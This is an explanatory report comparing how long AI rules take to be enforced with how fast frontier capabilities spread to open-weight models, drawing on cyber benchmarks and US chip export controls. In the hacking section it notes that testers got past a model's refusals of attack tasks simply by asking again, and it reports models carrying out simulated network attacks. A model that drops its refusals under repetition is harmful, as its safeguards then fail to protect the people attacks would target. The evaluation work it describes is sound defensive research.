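# Policy Latency and the Spread of Frontier AI Capabilities

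## What policy latency and capability diffusion mean

Policy latency is the time from the first public sign of a new AI capability, or of a loophole in an existing rule, until an authority is enforcing a rule against it. Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability from the few AI systems that first have it to many others. The diffusion lag is the time from a capability's first demonstration in a leading model to its wide availability, usually in an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The two intervals start at about the same time, and a government's chance of restricting a capability often depends on which ends first.

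People complained that law trails technology long before today's AI. Legal scholars call this lag the pacing problem. Gary Marchant described it in 2011 as a growing gap between emerging technologies and the law, and *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) applies the idea to robots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts general-purpose AI systems that improve significantly from month to month with major legislation that takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

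David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an earlier version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society could still control a technology but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

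Collingridge concluded that because early decisions will often be wrong, a society should prefer those it can easily reverse. Genus and Stirling describe two of his criteria: the time it takes to discover and remedy a mistake, and the "control cost", the cost of applying the remedy. Later writers have found the dilemma too simple. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind it, about timing, knowledge and the power to act, and questions whether they still hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, argues that the tension between knowledge and control is more fundamental than in Collingridge's account, which stresses sequence and leaves uncertainty implicit.

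AI also makes late control difficult for a different reason. Collingridge studied nuclear power, high-rise housing and large irrigation schemes, which were hard to change because so much money and infrastructure had been committed to them. Regulators can lose control of a capability in an open-weight model while hardly anyone depends on it, because copies sit on private machines around the world.

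### The steps of policy latency

Five things have to happen before a rule has force in practice. Officials notice the capability. A government decides that it calls for action. Someone drafts a rule and gets it approved. The rule takes effect, often after a transition period. Finally, an authority with staff and legal powers starts to enforce it.

These steps can take very different amounts of time, as the European Union's AI Act shows. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 without rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added a chapter on them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024. The chapter's obligations applied from August 2025, and from August 2026 the Commission could fine companies for breaching them. About 44 months passed between ChatGPT's release and the start of enforcement, more than half of them after the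 EU had adopted the Act.

Economists divide delay in a similar way, because governments also tend to act late when they try to soften recessions. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) quotes Milton Friedman's list of three lags, the first of which is the gap between the need for action and the recognition of that need. According to Lumen Learning's *Policy Implications of the Neoclassical Perspective*, it takes some months for statistics to signal a downturn clearly, and a few more for economists to confirm a recession. Bills go to committee only after that. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Should Policy Be Active or Passive?* calls everything up to the policy action the "inside lag" and the further wait for results the "outside lag". Policy latency corresponds roughly to the inside lag plus enforcement, and the outside lag adds further delay.

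Under Liu's fairly strict test, a lag ends when an enforceable obligation changes or a formal regulatory review opens. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not end it. The test for policy latency is stricter because opening a review is not enough, since the review may close without producing any rule.

The delay before a first rule is one of three delays that need to be measured separately. Another is the delay in updating a once-sound rule after changes in the technology have made it outdated. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* predicted that the AI Act, which took more than three years to make, would be difficult to amend. The EU did amend it in July 2026, though partly to allow more time. According to Liu, the obligations for one class of high-risk systems now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026.

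The remaining delay is the time needed to correct a rule that was a mistake from the start. Friedman thought this delay especially hard to shorten. In a passage reproduced by AIER, an American economics institute, he argues that inertia and political considerations inhibit the reversal of discretionary policies that turn out to point in the wrong direction. A government may issue an emergency order within days but take far longer to withdraw it. Judging a system only by how quickly it produces a first rule leaves out this delay.

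### How a capability spreads

Capabilities spread by several routes. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Access to chips determines who can do that computation, and chips deliver more computation per dollar each year. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the developer can skip much of the original work. Releasing open weights is the most abrupt route because it gives others the finished model.

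Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of the first two routes. Write f(i, t) for the performance that a developer can get at time t by spending i dollars on training computation. It rises with spending, and it also rises with time as chips and algorithms improve. Two effects follow:

1. Hold performance fixed, and the spending needed to reach it falls over time. This is the access effect.
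2. Hold spending fixed, and the performance it buys rises over time. This is the performance effect.

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe had introduced the same two effects for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). Together, the effects explain how capabilities can keep spreading even while the richest developers stay ahead. The richest developers reach a new capability first. Developers with smaller budgets can reach it later, but by then the richest have moved on to more advanced ones.

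The access effect can be large. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computation needed for that task every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computation would need four halvings, or 36 months, to match the leader's result through better algorithms alone. Measured lags for language models may differ, and distillation can shorten the wait. If the leader publishes the model's weights, the developer can simply download them.

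### Comparing the two clocks

Let W be the diffusion lag and L the policy latency, both in months and both counted from the same day. A rule against a fixed capability then has at most

W − L

months to work before the capability is widely available.

Suppose W is 6 months. A government that enforces a rule after one month (L = 1) gains up to five months in which only a few developers hold the capability and officials know whom to regulate. A government that needs 14 months gets 6 − 14 = −8, so its rule takes effect eight months after the capability became widely available. Moderate gains in speed may not help. If the slower government cut its latency from 14 months to 8, which would be very difficult administratively, its rule would still take effect two months after the capability became widely available.

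The five months in the example are a maximum. The outside lag uses up some of that time, since companies need time to comply and defenders need time to use the respite. Secrecy can shorten it further. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones. If a developer demonstrates a capability internally and keeps it secret for three months, rivals may continue to catch up before the policy process has begun, leaving two months instead of five.

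The formula is a simplification, and in some respects it is too gloppy to take literally.

A capability does not become widely available to everyone on a single date. A well-funded company may reproduce it a year before a hobbyist can, so W depends on whose access is the concern. A late rule can still slow further spread or limit what people do with a capability that has already spread. Pilz and colleagues treat the publication of weights as irreversible, but point out that computing power limits how many copies of a model someone can run, so overseeing large computing clusters still has some use. Governments can also control other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment.

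Some harms can occur without diffusion. A developer can misuse its own best model, lose control of it or cause an accident with it on the first day. For those harms, W is irrelevant and every month of L is a month of exposure.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

How much a delay matters depends on what the rule is for. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of target. A frontier target concerns whichever systems are most capable at the time. For example, a government might want to know how fast the leading developers are advancing. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid, however cheap that level becomes to reach.

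Toner explains the difference with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons. Suppose the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Enforcement would grow more invasive and less effective each year. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, but the cost of reaching a given AI capability does keep falling.

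Delay therefore weakens a policy aimed at a fixed capability more than one aimed at the frontier. If a reporting duty for the most advanced developers starts 14 months late, it misses some models, but the companies at the frontier are still few and easy to find. If a ban on one dangerous ability starts equally late, it may have to cover thousands of holders instead of three. Toner, for example, considers chip export controls useless for stopping someone with eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build the enormous clusters that frontier training requires.

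The distinction is less clear in practice. If legislators define the frontier with a fixed number and don't update it, a rule aimed at the frontier will eventually cover models that are no longer near it. Toner also partly accepts the argument that whoever holds the frontier can use it to defend against weaker models, so the lead matters even for misuse. Toner would use the lag mainly to build defences.

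### Four ways to prepare a rule in advance

Legislators and negotiators can do some of the slow work before the event that calls for it.

A standing delegation is a power granted in advance that lets an agency or treaty body act or amend a rule without new legislation or ratification. Central banks have one. According to Macmillan's textbook, a central bank can decide on and carry out a policy change in less than a day, whereas changing American taxes or spending needs the president and both houses of Congress.

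An automatic trigger is a rule that starts a preset response when a measured event occurs, without a new decision. Unemployment insurance works this way. When a recession puts people out of work, more people claim benefits and total payments rise without a new vote. Liu proposes a similar rule for warehouse robots. A review would start if the robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. Liu offers these numbers as illustrations and has not tested them.

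An indexed threshold is a legal limit that moves with a measured quantity. For example, American income-tax brackets rise with inflation each year, so Congress does not have to rewrite them. Indexing reduces the delay in updating a rule but does little about the delay in making the first one.

A pre-negotiated contingency is a response that the parties agree on before the event that calls for it. In a prenuptial agreement, for example, a couple settles how to divide their property while they are still on good terms. Unlike an automatic trigger, a pre-negotiated contingency may still need one of the parties to invoke it.

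All four still require someone to notice the problem. Liu notes that triggers work only once someone collects the data they depend on. Acting quickly can also be dangerous. Macmillan's textbook compares economic policy to steering a large ship, where a novice turns the rudder too far, sees the ship respond late, and then overcorrects.

Friedman's expectation that automatic responses would persist in error for less time than discretionary ones may not hold for AI. Unemployment payments fall when people find work, so the same measure starts and ends the response. A response triggered when a model reaches some level of ability would not end this way, because models do not usually lose abilities. Unless its drafters add an expiry date or a review, a mistaken response of this kind could stay in place indefinitely.

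### What dates can establish

A serious objection to the whole subject is that nobody has an agreed measure of adequate AI regulation. The common indices count laws, strategies and institutions, but these counts are little evidence of whether any of them reduced harm. Bank regulators turned the vague aim of safe banks into capital ratios that an auditor can check, but AI regulators have no equivalent. Without one, there is no common scale for judging whether the gap between AI and its governance is widening. The fact that rules take years while the technology changes in months doesn't settle the matter, because law can remain adequate while the activity it governs changes quickly, as fraud law can for decades even though the methods of fraud change every week.

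Dated cases avoid part of this difficulty because they allow both policy latency and capability diffusion to be measured in months. They can show whether an enforced rule came before or after wide availability, which step took longest, and how long a mistake remained after people pointed it out. But choosing the dates requires judgement. For the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the time to enforcement is about 44 months counted from ChatGPT and about 74 counted from GPT-3, the OpenAI language model of May 2020. Both starting points are defensible. The end of the diffusion lag is also a matter of judgement, since an open-weight model may match a leading one on a benchmark and still do worse in real use.

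Dates alone are also not enough to establish what a faster rule would have achieved. A late rule might have failed even if it had arrived on time, because of weak enforcement or a badly chosen target, and a capability that spread unchecked may have done little damage. The best-documented cases are probably unrepresentative too, since officials and journalists write most about cases where the timing went wrong.

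## How fast AI capabilities spread

Most measurements of the diffusion lag from 2025 and 2026 fall between three and eight months. A rule that takes six months to enforce would arrive in time if the lag were eight months, but three months too late if it were three.

Testers nearly always use the same basic procedure to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. They score an open-weight model, find when a closed model (one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service) first did as well, and count the time in between. They disagree mainly because they choose different tests and have different standards for what counts as doing as well.

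### General ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. From January to May 2026, the lag averaged four months.

The estimated lag depends on how catching up is defined. For each day of the period, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times on resampled data and counted an open model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This is a generous test, and when they instead required the open model's best estimate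 to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap heavily, so the models can be counted as level under a lenient test, though not under a strict one.

The gap in points also suggests that four months is a low estimate. The gap averaged 8 points in early 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is roughly seven months of progress.

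Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The count runs from the day a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to the day an open model with that score had its weights published. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind by December 3. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on December 1 and 177 two days later.

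Open models' lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so measuring it on release day gives its lowest value. Epoch's daily average includes the waiting time between releases, which makes it the better guide for a government that wants to know how far behind open models are on an ordinary day.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag from the length of tasks that models can complete. The evaluation group METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a person, and records the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, a gap of about 0.8 of a doubling. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is 4.4 months. Mozilla favours open models and describes the calculation as simplified, but the result is close to Epoch's.

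The US government's testing body found a longer lag. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The method comes from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

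A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting five fields equally, to get one ability score for each model. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own test results had placed V4 Pro level with models that were two months old.

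The lag was shorter, at six months, for the next leading open model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 overall.

### Hacking ability

Hacking is the best-measured of the AI capabilities that especially worry governments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber capabilities since 2023. In its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for models from January to September 2025.

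The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out how compiled software functions. Eighteen suit a technically minded person with little security experience, and eight need an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6, which the American developer Anthropic had released four months earlier.

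The higher figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier.

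The narrowing since 2025 is clearer on the short tasks than on the long network attacks. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks and cannot tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or for lack of persistence. The networks also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so they are easier than many real targets.

These results measure how quickly open models matched the frontier of early 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advanced that frontier with some of the largest gains AISI had recorded. Three months later, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it still well short of the leaders. It reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the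 best models gained full control of the program in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. But in one of its ten attempts on the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed the entire attack, which only four publicly released closed models had done in earlier tests.

The most recent estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), which used a version of Epoch's index built for cyber tests. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This lag is towards the top of AISI's range, but the two estimates used different tests, so the comparison does not establish that the gap widened again over the summer.

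A model that is half a year behind can still be useful to an attacker, particularly if it is cheap. A full run on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Safeguards did little to hinder AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

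### Why the figures differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend line for the shrinking gap between open and closed models on one popular index and found that it reached zero on that date. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks, the average gap was just under five months and had barely changed over time. On December 3, Raschka still put the leading open model three months behind on a related index from the same firm.

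Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that each benchmark suits models from a particular period, so it is a mistake to use one fixed set for models of all ages. One reason is that old tests become too easy. In CAISI's comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems on one mathematics test and GPT-5.5 solved all of them. When both scores are this close to the maximum, the test cannot show much of a gap between the models even if there is one.

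Developers also tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are kept secret, and suggests that their developers may push harder for high scores on public ones. The lag can be measured as the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model passing the same score. Around the middle of 2026, this lag was roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones.

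CAISI's results have the same pattern. On a public test of software repairs, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private software test that CAISI wrote, the scores were 44% and 78%. A faulty set-up probably doesn't explain the wider gap on PortBench, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on its own rented machines and first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results. Such faults can explain part of these gaps when testers run open models through outside hosting companies, as they often do.

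Some abilities also spread more slowly than others. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 led in building website interfaces but trailed clearly in professional office work. When several facts were hidden in a very long text, Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved 89% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro retrieved 41%. In an Epoch test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open models were about seven months behind. A regulator interested in one ability should therefore look for a measurement of that ability and use a general index only as a rough substitute.

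All of these counts start from the public release of a closed model. Epoch and Raschka both point out that companies may have had stronger models earlier, so the lag from the first internal demonstration is longer.

The figures also measure only how long open models took to catch up in the past. The diffusion lag that matters for a new rule is how long the newest closed models will stay ahead, which testers cannot yet measure. AISI warns that its figure of four to seven months does not predict when open models will repeat the April 2026 jump. If the frontier moves in jumps, the past average could easily be wrong by several months in either direction.

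The trend also differs between measurements. Between 2025 and 2026, the lag narrowed in AISI's cyber tests, widened slightly on Epoch's general index and stayed level in Dborin's average. It seems safest to assume a lag of around half a year, with no reliable trend up or down.

### Algorithmic progress

Capabilities would spread even if no company published its weights, because algorithmic progress raises the ability developers can get from a fixed amount of training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates this rise at 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4, so any single rate is approximate.

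Pilz, Heim and Brown cite an older study of image classifiers in which the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 system fell by 97.7%, or about 43-fold, in seven years. For language models, a widely used 2024 estimate was that efficiency doubled every eight months, or increased 2.83-fold a year. Epoch AI's newer estimate is higher, with developers needing around six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability.

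A worked example shows how much the rate matters. If a training run needs N chips today and methods improve by a factor of r each year, the same result after t years needs

N / r^t

chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) starts with a model that took 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, in 2022. At a rate of about three times a year, the same model would take about 1,100 of them in 2024. At Epoch's rate of six it would take about 280.

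The same work estimates that computation per dollar also grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, or 1.7 over two years. With both improvements, a run that cost $100 million would cost about $6.6 million two years later at the slower rate and $1.6 million at the faster one. A mid-sized company could afford the first amount, and a well-funded university group could afford the second.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) poses a serious challenge to these averages. It argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 may come from just two changes: a switch to the transformer design and a better balance between model size and training data. Both save a large share of the computation in a very large training run, but a much smaller share in a small one. If this is right, the headline rates describe what the biggest developers gained, and a small laboratory would catch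 up more slowly than the formula implies.

Yet open-weight developers have caught up faster than the formula implies. According to Epoch's data, training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about 5.8 × 10^24, roughly one-eleventh as much. It came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as high, 148.2 against 150.0. At a sixfold yearly improvement, closing an 11-fold gap in computation should take about 16 months.

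Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and OpenAI may not have used its computation very efficiently. Moonshot's methods may also have been better than average. But ten months is a large difference for these factors alone to explain, and distillation from stronger models is another likely cause.

Running a model becomes cheaper too, although price is a less direct measure of technical progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten a year. Some of this comes from better methods and chips, and the rest from economic forces. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token (the small chunk of text by which developers charge) fell by a factor of more than ten between April 2023 and March 2025. Mozilla found that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4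 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, which is only about a factor of three a year. Prices can also rise. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times.

Any of these rates could change. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that algorithmic progress comes largely from ordinary research and engineering, which AI systems may take over relatively early. If they do, capabilities would spread faster. In simulations, Epoch AI could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. That would be quick for an official statistic, but it is a large part of a six-month lag.

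### What the access and performance effects mean for a regulator

Falling costs let more developers achieve a given capability (the access effect) and let the leaders build more capable systems (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues describe both effects across three groups: large investors who advance the frontier, secondary companies with substantial but smaller budgets, and individuals or academic groups with very little computing power. Each group reaches a given capability in turn, while the leaders move on to more advanced ones.

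Epoch's index shows a similar pattern. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023. By October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 and still did not rank first (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Open models rose almost as far over the same years, staying roughly seven or eight points behind on average.

Because of the access effect, the number of parties able to build a dangerous system keeps growing even if nobody breaks a rule. Once private individuals can train one, regulators may not know who they are. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available, either by building defences or intervening in the spread of a few especially harmful ones.

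The performance effect helps regulators more. If the largest investors encounter new dangers first, requiring a few companies to test their models and share the results gives advance notice of dangerous capabilities that many others will have later. Those companies can also use their better models for defence.

Both advantages have limits. Developers do not always notice what their models can do, and some dangerous abilities may be discovered only after release, too late for advance notice. A better model also may not help the defender. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a highly capable protein predictor that still cannot easily find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. Watching only the developers that use the most computation would also miss specialised models like AlphaFold, a protein-structure system that took about a thousandth of the computation of OpenAI's GPT-3.

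The leaders' advantage could also shrink. Some tasks have a ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Reading handwritten digits reached that point in the early 2000s. Once the leaders hit a ceiling, the access effect continues and the others catch up. If some form of attack has such a ceiling, an attacker with an old model would eventually be as dangerous as one with the newest.

The three-group model assumes that each group's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that each group can use only the models it trains itself. Large investors have raised their spending over time, which tends to keep them further ahead. Open weights have the opposite effect, since they let people use models they could never afford to train.

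### Spread to consumer hardware

Someone who can download a model may not be able to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for instance, has about a trillion parameters, far more than a home computer can handle. Those who run the largest open models therefore tend to be companies with their own servers or customers who rent them, and a government can still reach many of these users.

Smaller models catch up with frontier models within months. In August 2025 Epoch found that models able to run on a single high-end gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost less than $2,500, according to the Longterm Wiki's copy of Epoch's text. Epoch expects the lag to be somewhat longer in real use, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

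More recent figures support that caution. In Mozilla's comparison from September 2026, the best open model of any size scored three points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. The best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leader, and the best model for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. For a rule aimed at lone attackers, the date a capability reaches home computers matters more than the date it first appears in an open model of any size, because once a model runs on a gaming card, the government has no hosting company to regulate.

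## US chip export rules, 2022 to 2026

Unlike open-weight models, which anyone can copy, the chips that train them must be manufactured and shipped. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of those chips to slow China's progress in AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the rules and has had to fix them several times because companies kept finding lawful ways around them. The quickest fix took seven months and the slowest more than three years.

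### The October 2022 rule

The US government began by telling Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in a letter on August 26, 2022, that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. Lawyers call this an is-informed letter. It binds only the company that receives it and can take effect the same day.

Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages on October 7, 12 and 21. It was an interim final rule, meaning it took effect before the public commented on it. Sellers needed a licence to send the listed chips to China, and BIS would refuse most applications.

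When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the 2022 rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it defended the speed of the original by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. The speed also caused problems. BIS received 43 sets of comments covering 78 topics, and one commenter complained that the agency had not seemed ready to explain its own rule. BIS replied that it had expected some unintended effects and had asked for comments partly for that reason.

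The rule identified a restricted chip by two measurements. One was its processing performance, which BIS now calls total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = T × b

Here T is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips can usually do about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by the length gives about the same score at either length. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it does about 1,979 trillion, which gives about the same score. The older A100 scores 4,992.

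Both chips exceeded the limit of 4,800. But the rule covered a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). A manufacturer could therefore avoid the rule by keeping a chip below either limit.

Nvidia responded to the October 2022 rule by slowing the links between the chips it sold to Chinese customers. In November 2022, it confirmed that it was selling them the A800, an A100 with its links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in March 2023, with the H100's processing performance for AI work but links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

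Slower links make training harder because developers split a large model across many chips, which have to exchange intermediate results, and a chip waiting for data does no useful work. Programmers can reduce the wait by dividing the model in ways that need less traffic, or by scheduling the exchanges while the chips are calculating. The bandwidth limit therefore gave Chinese developers an engineering problem but left them nearly all of the chips' computing power.

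### The 2023 repair and DeepSeek-V3

BIS announced a revised rule on October 17, 2023, after learning that chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule dropped the bandwidth condition, so a data-center chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence even if its links to other chips were slow.

To keep buyers from replacing each restricted chip with several smaller ones, BIS also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-center chip with a TPP of only 1,600 would need a licence if its performance density was at least 5.92. For a band of weaker chips, sellers could give BIS notice and wait 25 days for an answer.

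Most of the rule was due to take effect on November 17, after a 30-day delay that BIS had added in response to complaints about the 2022 rules. But on October 23 the government told Nvidia to apply the new requirements immediately. By then the A800 had been on sale for about eleven months and the H800 for seven.

Those seven months mattered a good deal. In December 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that rivalled leading closed models of the time on many tests. According to its technical report, the company trained it on 2,048 H800s, using 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek's engineers avoided the method of splitting a model across chips that requires the most communication between them, and they overlapped much of the remaining communication with computation.

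Chinese companies could lawfully buy H800s from about March to October 23, 2023. DeepSeek did not publish its purchase dates, but chips bought in that period remained lawful to use, and V3 came out 14 months after that period ended. V3 is evidence that the 2022 limit was badly chosen and that BIS took a year to fix it, since American law had allowed Nvidia to sell the H800. It is weaker evidence that export controls do not work, though people often cite it as proof of that.

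### The H20 and the reversals of 2025

Nvidia then designed the H20 for the new limits, and news of it appeared in November 2023, within weeks of the rule. A data-center chip needed a licence or advance notice if it scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 scores 2,368 with a density of about 2.9, so it fell just short of the first threshold on score and the second on density.

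This time processing performance did fall, to about 15% of the H100's, so the H20 is a poor chip for training. But it reads from its memory faster than the H100 does, and memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can generate text for users. BIS had written its limits mainly with training in mind, and the H20 was good at running trained models.

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that H20 sales to China would need a licence, 17 months after the first reports of the chip. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. The restriction lasted about three months in practice. In July, Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Chinese regulators then discouraged their own companies from buying the chip.

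In December 2025 President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on January 15, provided for case-by-case review of licence applications for chips in that class. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 and nearly seven times that of the H20, which the government had blocked nine months before the revision.

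The policy on the H20 changed because the administration changed its mind about the trade, so the case does not simply show a slow rule-maker catching up. Officials sent the April 2025 letter quickly once they had decided to, and a faster procedure would also have sped up the reversals.

### Remote access

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent one abroad. It sends its data to a data center in a country such as Malaysia, trains a model there and brings the weights home. According to Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* ("China's great AI migration", 2026), four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in early March 2025 with 60 hard drives in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips there. Other companies connected to rented servers abroad over the internet.

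BIS had long held that renting out computation was not an export, because nothing left the data center. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, eight years before the 2022 chip controls.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security made the earliest clear official acknowledgement that cloud services could undermine those controls. A commenter on the 2022 rule had warned that Chinese customers could move their work to computers in other countries. The Bureau replied that it was "also concerned" about this and was considering a response. It cited credible reports that Chinese companies were already using data centers outside China, and asked cloud providers and others for ideas on regulation.

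The rule against it took effect on November 19, 2026, 37 months later. The delay would be most of a year longer if counted from the comment.

| Gap in the rules | First public sign | Restriction takes effect | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 | October 2023 | 11 |
| H800 | March 2023 | October 2023 | 7 |
| H20 | November 2023 | April 2025, eased in July | 17 |
| Remote access | October 2023 | November 2026 | 37 |

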